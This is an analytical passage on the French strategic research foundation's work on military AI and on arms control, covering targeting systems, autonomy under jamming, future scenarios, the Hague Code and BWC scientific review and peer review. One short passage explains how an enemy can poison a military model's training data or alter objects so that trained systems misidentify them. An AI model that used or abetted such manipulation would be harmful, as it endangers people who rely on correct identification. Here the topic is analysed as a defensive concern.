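Evidence also supports the paper's top score for understanding, but it suggests that the paper rated command and agility too low. The paper cited Maven, an American programme that in 2018 was helping analysts find Islamic State targets in drone footage. In the American-Israeli campaign against Iran in early 2026, de Roucy-Rochegonde writes, Maven's successor helped to strike more than 900 targets in twelve hours. At that speed it is hard to separate intelligence work from the decision to fire. She adds that Israeli operators using Lavender, another targeting system, had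 only a few dozen seconds to approve a target. The paper predicted that AI would shorten the decision cycle but covered the effect on human judgement in much less detail.

### Data, deception and jamming

Mazzucchi and colleagues thought data, more than algorithms, would be the army's main difficulty. A system learns to recognise a tank from large numbers of examples, and the army's best examples come from its own operations, many of which are classified. If the army guards these examples closely, it has too few to train a system on, but hiring a company to do the training means giving that company secrets.

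General-purpose models have partly eased this problem because they need fewer examples for each new task. But the *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), the ministry's AI strategy, pointed out that civilian firms don't build systems for military radar, sonar or infrared data.

The authors also saw a trade-off in how to train a system. In supervised training, specialists check what the machine learns, which is slow but makes its reliability easier to judge. In unsupervised training, the machine finds patterns for itself. They thought this would help it adapt to unfamiliar places, but that engineers might not be able to tell how far to trust it. As a warning, they cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist posts within hours of interacting with Twitter users in 2016. The choice is less stark today because developers commonly train a model on unlabelled data and then correct it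 with human feedback, but reliability is still hard to judge. De Roucy-Rochegonde notes that operators know what types of intelligence feed a targeting system, but not which items led it to choose a particular target.

An enemy can exploit this by supplying false data. It can corrupt the training examples so that a system learns to misidentify things, or alter an object's appearance in ways people can't see, so that a trained system fails to recognise it. Both cause more false alarms and missed targets. The authors expected the leading military powers to develop such techniques alongside their own AI. Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l'ère de l'IA de défense* still treats attacks on a military model or its training data as an open problem.

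On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. It was one of the worst recent errors, and it happened without any deception. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, and de Roucy-Rochegonde writes that no AI program had identified it as outdated. Old data can pass all three tests that Mazzucchi and colleagues had set for military data: integrity, confidentiality and availability.

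The best forecast by the foundation's researchers was about jamming. An army uses robots to keep people out of danger, but an enemy may cut the link between robot and operator. The robot must then stop, which makes it useless, or continue alone, which raises the legal objections to autonomous weapons. Le Grand Continent, a Paris-based journal, reports that Ukraine has been testing thousands of small attack drones with onboard AI that can carry on when jamming breaks the connection to the pilot. Bertrand Rondepierre, head of the French defence AI agency, told deputies that near-permanent jamming in Ukraine showed the need for autonomy in every aircraft and drone France deploys (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bertrand Rondepierre*, Assemblée nationale, 2025). The need to operate despite jamming seems more likely to erode human control than any wish to hand decisions to machines.

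### Advice to the army, and what the ministry built

The study's recommendations were mostly about staffing and organisation. Mazzucchi and colleagues wanted to take AI out of the signals branch and give it an office close to the army's chief of staff. The army's technical section would certify systems, its computing centre would train them, and units near the front would do basic maintenance. They proposed paying civilian specialists according to skill rather than rank, creating a career path for senior officers, and training sergeants in three stages on the navy's model. Because few uses were specific to the army, they preferred a data platform shared by all the armed forces and run by the ministry rather than its suppliers.

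Much of this resembles what the ministry did later. It created AMIAD, its agency for defence AI, on 1 May 2024, within a programme worth about €2 billion up to 2030. Rondepierre told deputies that the agency had 105 staff at its Brittany site by January 2025 and that three quarters of its recruitment was technical. He described bringing skills back inside the ministry as a break with decades of outsourcing, and said confidential data could not circulate freely. But AMIAD serves the whole ministry, so the army did not get quite the structure the study proposed.

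The resemblance is weak evidence that the study influenced anyone. The ministry's strategy appeared eight months after the study, but both drew on ideas already common in Paris, and Mazzucchi and colleagues relied on the mathematician Cédric Villani's 2018 report on French AI. The agency also differs from the study on retention. Mazzucchi and colleagues worried that specialists would leave before gaining the five to ten years of experience needed to run teams, whereas Rondepierre said he had built the agency on the assumption that many would move to industry.

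Pendragon, which AMIAD runs with the army's future combat command, will be a harder test of French doctrine. It is due to give the army its first robotic combat unit by summer 2027, with about 15 ground robots and 60 aerial drones. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that they will be able to carry out missions in complete autonomy. French policy allows robots to navigate and scout without help but not to choose whom to attack, and complete autonomy could mean either.

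Arcadia, a command-and-control system involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, failed to win European funding in October 2026 because it seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). The 2019 study had warned against dependence on American software, but a national alternative is costly if European partners won't help pay for it.

### Three scenarios for 2035

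An annex to the study describes three scenarios for 2035, without giving probabilities. In Scenario A, civilian companies lead, talks at the UN stall, and the armed forces adapt commercial products that often fail to meet military needs. Specialists leave after two to six years, and most AI is used away from the front. In Scenario B, advances by the United States, China and Russia alarm French leaders, who respond with a large national plan. Quantum computing matures, and soldiers use drone swarms to map cities, but machines are still not allowed to open fire on their own. In Scenario C, a campaign by Silicon Valley executives, religious leaders and trade unions turns Americans against military AI. The United States then freezes its own programmes and persuades NATO and the UN to restrict those of other countries.

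The three scenarios were described as mutually exclusive, but France in 2026 has elements of two. The stalled UN talks and the leading role of civilian companies match Scenario A. The national plan and the political urgency match Scenario B, although the quantum breakthrough in that scenario has not happened. Ukraine has gone beyond both scenarios by testing weapons that kill without a human decision.

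Scenario C looks the least likely, because Washington has moved in the opposite direction. The scenario drew on Google's reluctance to work on Maven, and companies still try to limit military uses of their products. But de Roucy-Rochegonde recounts that in March 2026 US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over such limits. In her view, the company had in effect vetoed a military use of its technology. The dispute supports the study's warning about suppliers, although the disarmament movement it described has not appeared.

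The researchers were also right to worry about armed groups, which they expected to gain a temporary local advantage from free software and hobby drones by about 2035. Only ten non-state groups had access to armed drones in 2010, according to de Roucy-Rochegonde's figures, while 469 used them in attacks in 2025.

### Ukraine and the Observatoire des conflits futurs

Vincent Tourret, who worked at the FRS from 2018 to 2022 and remains an associate researcher, argues in *Design, Destroy, Dominate* (2025), a paper for Ifri, that the mass use of drones in Ukraine appears to meet the conditions for a military revolution. He treats "dronization" as a principle that transforms how forces fight, rather than as one more type of equipment. In *Ukraine 1000 Jours de Guerre* (2025), a study for the army, Amaudric du Chaffaut found no fundamental break. He saw very old methods of fighting alongside an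 unprecedented abundance of technology.

The disagreement is partly over what counts as a revolution. Drones now threaten anyone who moves near the front, which has changed how soldiers fight, but the trenches and slow advances resemble those of 1916. If a revolution must restore movement or produce quick victories, drones haven't brought one about yet. Tourret has the better case if forcing armies to reorganise around a new weapon is enough.

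In spring 2022, Tourret and Philippe Gros, a senior FRS researcher, judged it plausible in *Guerre en Ukraine* that Russia would not win militarily with the forces it had then committed. They attributed this to Moscow's failure to expect fierce resistance and probably also to structural weaknesses. The long war of attrition since then has supported their forecast, which had little to do with AI. Gros later testified before the Assemblée nationale about Ukraine's need for weapons.

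Gros also manages the FRS side of the Observatoire des conflits futurs, with Elie Tenenbaum of Ifri. According to Ifri's *Observatory on Future Conflicts*, the two institutes run this programme for the headquarters of the army, navy and air force, and it studies conflict and weapons up to 2040. It is also meant to give junior researchers a start and to build ties between the armed forces and independent research. The programme is part of the foundation's work on autonomy, but its main published finding on the subject comes from an Ifri study rather than an FRS researcher. De Rochegonde (2022), who now publishes as de Roucy-Rochegonde, found in *Deus ex machina* that most military powers were developing autonomy despite campaigns for a moratorium.

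### China, Taiwan and cyber operations

Mazzucchi and colleagues named China and the United States as the leaders in military AI. They described no Chinese weapon, however, and China appears mostly as a competitor that sets the pace. In Scenario C it is the only country besides the United States to keep a strong AI industry. They attributed heavy American investment in resilient networks to fear of Chinese and especially Russian electronic warfare. "Intelligentised" war has since become the declared goal of Chinese military modernisation, a change that de Roucy-Rochegonde dates to a 2019 white paper. The foundation's Asia specialists, such as Valérie Niquet on China and Antoine Bondaz, who has run a programme on Taiwan, are better known for work on diplomacy and regional security than on software.

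Mazzucchi had more to say about cyber operations, the subject of *Gagner les cyberconflits*, a book he co-wrote in 2015. The 2019 study proposes three defensive uses of AI: inspecting traffic for suspicious transfers, spotting users who behave unusually, and detecting attacks that rely on fabricated data. It warns that an intruder who gets between a robot and its operator could feed false information to both, so encryption matters even more for robots than for ordinary computers. These arguments about protecting networks don't address whether a state can deter cyberattacks by threatening to retaliate. AMIAD also works on cyber operations, but Rondepierre told deputies that the details were too secret for a public hearing.

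## Arms control for new technologies, and scientific review of the biological and chemical weapons bans

Arms control has traditionally depended on inspectors counting missiles and launchers against a maximum agreed by governments. Counting works badly for software, which anyone can copy, and for biology, where the same laboratory could be working on a vaccine or a weapon. FRS researchers have addressed this problem mostly in work on missiles and on biological and chemical weapons, and less often on AI.

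*Les impacts de la convergence technologique sur les accords de désarmement* (Nexon and Binder, 2014) examined for the defence ministry how the merging of chemistry, biology, computing and engineering affects disarmament agreements. Élisande Nexon was a researcher at the FRS and Patrice Binder a retired military doctor. They pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid purposes, not technologies. A state may study a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and the same rule covers microbes that nobody has discovered yet. The bans therefore don't go out of date, but verifying a purpose is much harder than inspecting a missile.

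Twelve years ago, Nexon and Binder found that no advance in the previous decade had undermined the biological or chemical weapons ban. They argued that people won't necessarily misuse a new dual-use technology, because politics, money and social attitudes also matter. But they thought breakthroughs were hard to predict and wanted governments to keep watching for them.

FRS work tends to favour adding transparency measures to existing bans over new bans or rules of behaviour. On autonomous weapons, Nexon and Binder listed options ranging from no regulation to a complete ban, including voluntary rules and a moratorium, but did not choose one. On missiles and biology, the foundation has focused on declarations and visits, which governments accept more readily than inspections because they reveal less. This approach also suits the foundation's clients, since the EU pays for its work on missile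 transparency and France proposed the visits.

### Missiles and the Hague Code

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation is a political commitment from 2002. It had 143 subscribing states by November 2022, up from 93 at the start. Maitre (2024) explains in *The HCoC and New Technologies* that each state makes an annual declaration about its ballistic missiles and its policy on disarmament treaties. Each state also gives notice before launching a missile or a space rocket, which makes other governments less likely to mistake a test for an attack. Austria runs the online platform where subscribers share these documents. Subscribers promise "maximum restraint" in developing missiles but may still build them.

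Maitre thinks the Code handles new technology well because it covers missiles and rockets however they are built, whereas members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group, have to keep updating a list of components. But she thinks the Code may not cover a hypersonic glider that spends most of its flight off a ballistic path. It may also leave out reusable rockets, because the text mentions only expendable ones. She proposes a small amendment for rockets, and suggests that interested states agree informally on which borderline launches to report.

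AI affects the Code less directly. If software can find mobile launchers in satellite images, the states that own them have more reason to hide them and may become less willing to share information. Maitre answers that the Code doesn't require states to reveal where their missiles are deployed. That should satisfy a government worried specifically about locations, but not one that thinks any openness helps its enemies. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan had not yet joined the Code when she wrote.

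The EU has financed the foundation's research and outreach on the Code since December 2008, according to the foundation's *Description of the project*. The EU Council renewed its support in December 2025 and again made the foundation the implementing agency (FRS, *EU Council Decision 2025/2598 in support of the HCoC*, 2025). Some of the money supports a youth group, which brought together seventeen fellows between 2023 and 2025 for workshops and a joint report. The foundation invited applications for a second group in March 2026 (FRS, *HCoC Youth Group second edition*, 2026). The growth in subscriptions is poor evidence that this outreach works, because the count starts six years before the EU began paying for it.

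### Rules of behaviour in space

The Code covers space rockets because the technology that puts a satellite into orbit can also help a state build a long-range missile. This connects it with the foundation's research on space, the speciality of its director, Xavier Pasco. He opened and closed the foundation's *Awareness-building session on HCoC in Paris*, where speakers from the American company Bigelow Aerospace and the rocket developer European Launch Vehicle discussed launch technology and technology transfers. Maitre also draws on a 2024 FRS paper by Christian Maire about small launchers. She expects new launch patterns if some of the many start-ups in this business succeed.

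In space, too, rules of behaviour can work better than bans on equipment. A satellite that can approach and repair another can also damage it, so banning the hardware would mean giving up useful machines. Governments have tried to restrict particular acts instead. In 2022 the United States, and later France, promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from Earth, because the debris endangers everyone's satellites. Other countries can track the debris, so they would notice a broken promise. A country with the right sensors can likewise detect a launch that was not announced under the Hague Code, but there is no comparable signal in biology.

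### Why the BWC needs scientific advice

BWC members are supposed to submit annual declarations on matters such as their biological defence research, but only 54 per cent did so in 2023. In *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives*, a study for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, Espona (2024) adds that some declarations are incomplete and that the treaty's support unit has no mandate to assess them.

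A science and technology review can identify new kinds of research that treaty members ought to declare, safeguards that are out of date, and new techniques that the treaty may not clearly cover, but it can't detect cheating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a standing board of scientists does this work. When Nexon and Binder compared the two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention had only its small support unit and a recently added permanent item on its meeting agenda.

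BWC members could set up a body open to every state, a small expert panel, or both. An open body's findings are harder to dismiss because every government has a voice, but governments may use that voice to weaken the findings. A small panel can work faster, though states without a seat may not trust it. In 2022 the members decided to develop one mechanism for science and another for international cooperation, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). UNU-CRIS, a United Nations University institute, compares the science mechanism to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

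The current draft combines the two designs: a large Review Group would discuss scientific developments, and a smaller Reporting Committee would work alongside it. Delegates have also discussed temporary working groups on particular subjects, but in February 2026 they were still debating how to create them, according to CBW Events (2026), a reporting service on the talks. In the version they discussed that month, the Review Group would meet in private, with rules for observers (CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)).

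Long before this draft, Nexon and Binder wrote that useful advice would require scientists from several disciplines who were still doing research and also understood the treaties. They also asked whether a review should treat every development alike or study a few in depth. Temporary working groups would allow in-depth study. Closed meetings could make it harder to include working scientists, depending on whom governments send.

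Much of their advice was for France, which could act on it without waiting for other governments to agree. They recommended a permanent national system for monitoring science, using existing committees instead of a new body. They also wanted France to submit its own scientific assessment to each treaty's review conferences and to hold an annual seminar. The seminar would be modelled on one the FRS had organised for the defence ministry in February 2013 at Inserm, the French medical research institute, where participants discussed the effect of merging technologies on both treaties (Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Technological convergence* (2013)).

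### Where the talks stand

The Working Group on strengthening the BWC is due to hold its tenth session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). Its mandate then runs out. After the August session, 93.5 per cent of the draft was highlighted either in green, for text the group has agreed, or in yellow, for text agreed only in informal consultations, Richard Guthrie reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

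That percentage makes a deal look closer than it is. The remaining text includes some of the hardest disputes, and no government has to stand by the parts it has accepted unless the group agrees on the whole document (CBW Events (2026)). In August delegates settled how to fill the Reporting Committee and what the Review Group should discuss, but they did not finish the wording on technology transfer restrictions or on what future verification talks might cover.

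Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic about December but that failure could make the process implode. Guthrie reports that some individual delegates already wonder whether a different forum would work better. He thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. If the group agrees, its report will go to the treaty's next review conference, due in 2027.

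French officials blame Moscow for much of the delay. Catherine Calothy, a deputy director at the foreign ministry, told members of the National Assembly in February 2026 that Russia was blocking the institutions for controlling biological weapons (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026)). Benjamin Hautecouverture of the FRS also took part in the hearing.

### AI in biology

Calothy was also sceptical about an American proposal to use AI to check compliance with the BWC, telling deputies that nobody knew how it would work. The United States had presented the idea at a side event in Geneva two months earlier, but left many aspects unresolved, according to CBW Events (2025). One difficulty is a shortage of data. Software could check declarations for inconsistencies, but almost half of the treaty's members submit none, and a government hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to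 declare it.

FRS does not appear to have published a study of AI in biology. The closest is Nexon and Binder's report, which lists bioinformatics and computing tools among the technologies that drive progress in other fields. They also describe the spread of knowledge and skills as a general trend. AI systems that answer expert questions could speed up that spread, which makes Nexon and Binder's argument that a technology's existence doesn't lead to its misuse less reassuring. They also expected scientific advances to improve detection, diagnosis and treatment, so they would probably have wanted any review to cover both risks and benefits.

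Other organisations have tested how such a review might work. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, gathered scientists from all five UN regional groups in Trieste to simulate a BWC advisory meeting on the benefits and risks of AI. The network described the exercise in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

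### Peer review, step by step

In December 2011, about ten years after negotiations on an inspection system collapsed, France proposed peer review as a different way to strengthen the BWC. Under peer review, a country invites others to examine how it carries out the treaty. The model was the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review each other's rules against money laundering. The French working paper for the BWC Seventh Review Conference (2011) credits many of its ideas to an article by R. Lennane, so the FRS was probably not the main source of the proposal.

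The first exercise took place in and around Paris on 4–6 December 2013. France invited experts from Canada, China, Germany, India, Mexico, Morocco, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Espona, they began at the foreign ministry, where French officials explained how France licenses work with dangerous microbes, controls exports and teaches scientists about safety and security. They then visited two laboratories, one at the Pasteur Institute in Paris and one for animal health in Maisons-Alfort, and talked to the staff. They spent the last day at the FRS and filled in a questionnaire.

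France reported the results to the other BWC members a year later. The visitors had found the laboratories especially useful because they could see how the rules worked in practice. Some wanted to hear from more ministries, while others wanted to cover fewer subjects in more depth. Some also doubted the value of peer review under the BWC and preferred formal verification.

Five more exercises followed, and their hosts adapted the method considerably.

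| Host | Date | Reviewers | What the host showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | December 2013 | Experts from nine countries | Regulations and two laboratories |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | June–November 2015 | Each other's officials | Treaty declarations and five facilities |
| Germany | August 2016 | Over 20 diplomats and experts from 21 countries | A military research institute |
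| Morocco | May 2017 | 16 foreign experts | Regulations and five institutions |
| Georgia | November 2018 | 19 experts from 17 countries | A public health research centre |
| Kyrgyzstan | August 2022 | Officials from five countries and several international bodies | Laws, policies and a draft biosafety bill |

The host decides whom to invite. Germany opened its exercise to any interested member, and Georgia chose its experts after an open call, but the Benelux countries admitted no outsiders. The German and Georgian visits came closest to inspections. Visitors could examine rooms and equipment, ask to see documents, interview staff and request photographs. In Munich, the institute's staff helped the visitors write their summary, which was good for cooperation but made the report less independent. Georgia attached its visitors' report to the paper it submitted to the BWC. The written assessments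 from the Benelux exercise never became public.

Nexon and Binder write that the foreign ministry organised the Paris exercise with the FRS's collaboration, and Espona lists the FRS as the exercise's civil society participant. This is better evidence of the FRS's usefulness than most of what people cite for its influence, because the FRS helped turn a French proposal into something other countries copied. But the FRS was helping to carry out a policy that France had already announced. In 2016, France and twelve other members failed to get language encouraging such voluntary exercises into the review conference's final document.

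The FRS had a larger role in three exercises on Article VII, under which BWC members help a state that a violation has put in danger. It ran the exercises with UN bodies, in Geneva in 2016 and in Lomé and Geneva in 2019, with funding from the French foreign ministry. In *Triggering BTWC Article VII*, an FRS presentation, Zanders (2019) describes how participants worked through the period between the detection of an outbreak and a decision by the UN Security Council. The discussion in Lomé showed that members still had to work out how help under the treaty would relate to ordinary aid in a health emergency (The Trench's *Deciding on emergency assistance in case of biological weapons use*).

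### Can a voluntary visit show compliance?

Several governments think peer review is worse than nothing because it may reassure people without good reason. Iran warned of a "false sense of assurance", and Cuba doubted that a completely voluntary exercise could assess how a country applies the treaty. In October 2018 Russia complained in a diplomatic note that one exercise had created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". Some governments also fear that visits will distract from negotiations on real inspections. China takes a milder position, saying that voluntary measures should help bring about a binding verification agreement rather than get in its way.

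The critics are largely right about compliance. A host that chooses which buildings to show could pass a tour whether or not it was cheating, so a clean report does little to show that it complies. The experts in Georgia saw nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes, which is mild evidence about that centre and almost none about the rest of the country.

There is a stronger case for peer review as a way to improve national rules. In Morocco the visitors recommended drawing up a list of dangerous materials and creating a body to coordinate the ministries, and a year later Moroccan and American officials held a seminar to plan how to do so. Kyrgyzstan used its exercise to work on its draft biosafety law and prepare a request for foreign assistance. A host can gain these benefits without proving that it complies with the weapons ban. It is less certain that they last, since Espona found it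 unclear how far countries later fixed the problems that visitors identified.

Her study is the most detailed comparison of the exercises, but it has links to their supporters. The EU, which promotes peer review, funded the project, and Nexon commented on early drafts. Espona still covers the objections at length, and she proposes standard agendas, agreed criteria for what hosts must show, and ways to measure the results. Agreed criteria would address part of the criticism, though hosts would still be free not to invite anyone.

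The draft that goes to Geneva in December 2026 includes voluntary measures. In August, the delegate in charge of the section on declarations offered text that balanced changes to the forms with voluntary measures. Guthrie reports that Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider it, and that the group agreed on an amended version the same afternoon.

### The chemical weapons comparison

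The CWC already has the kind of scientific advisory system that BWC members are trying to create. Independent experts on its Scientific Advisory Board advise the director-general of the OPCW, the treaty's enforcement body. The director-general can set up temporary working groups in consultation with the board. Nexon and Binder drew on one such group's work on the merging of chemistry and biology. The group had recommended that people working on the two treaties keep in regular contact.

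They agreed, because some substances, such as toxins, fall under both treaties, and each treaty's officials might leave them to the other's. But they didn't want to merge the treaties, and argued that science can converge without the law or politics converging too. Nexon had already written about the CWC's progress since 2008 for the Observatoire de la non-prolifération's *3e Conférence d'examen de la CIAC* (2013), a special issue of a French bulletin. The OPCW's director-general also contributed to the issue.

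The CWC also depends heavily on inspectors. Calothy told deputies in February 2026 that international control of chemical weapons works, and that efforts to identify and destroy Syria's stocks and to monitor Russian use in Ukraine were advancing, though slowly and with difficulty. Serge Sur, a law professor at the same hearing, called the CWC the most complete arms control arrangement because it combines very intrusive verification with sanctions. The scientific board helps the OPCW keep up with new chemistry, but it could not verify compliance alone. The BWC draft would create a source of scientific advice and leave verification to further talks.
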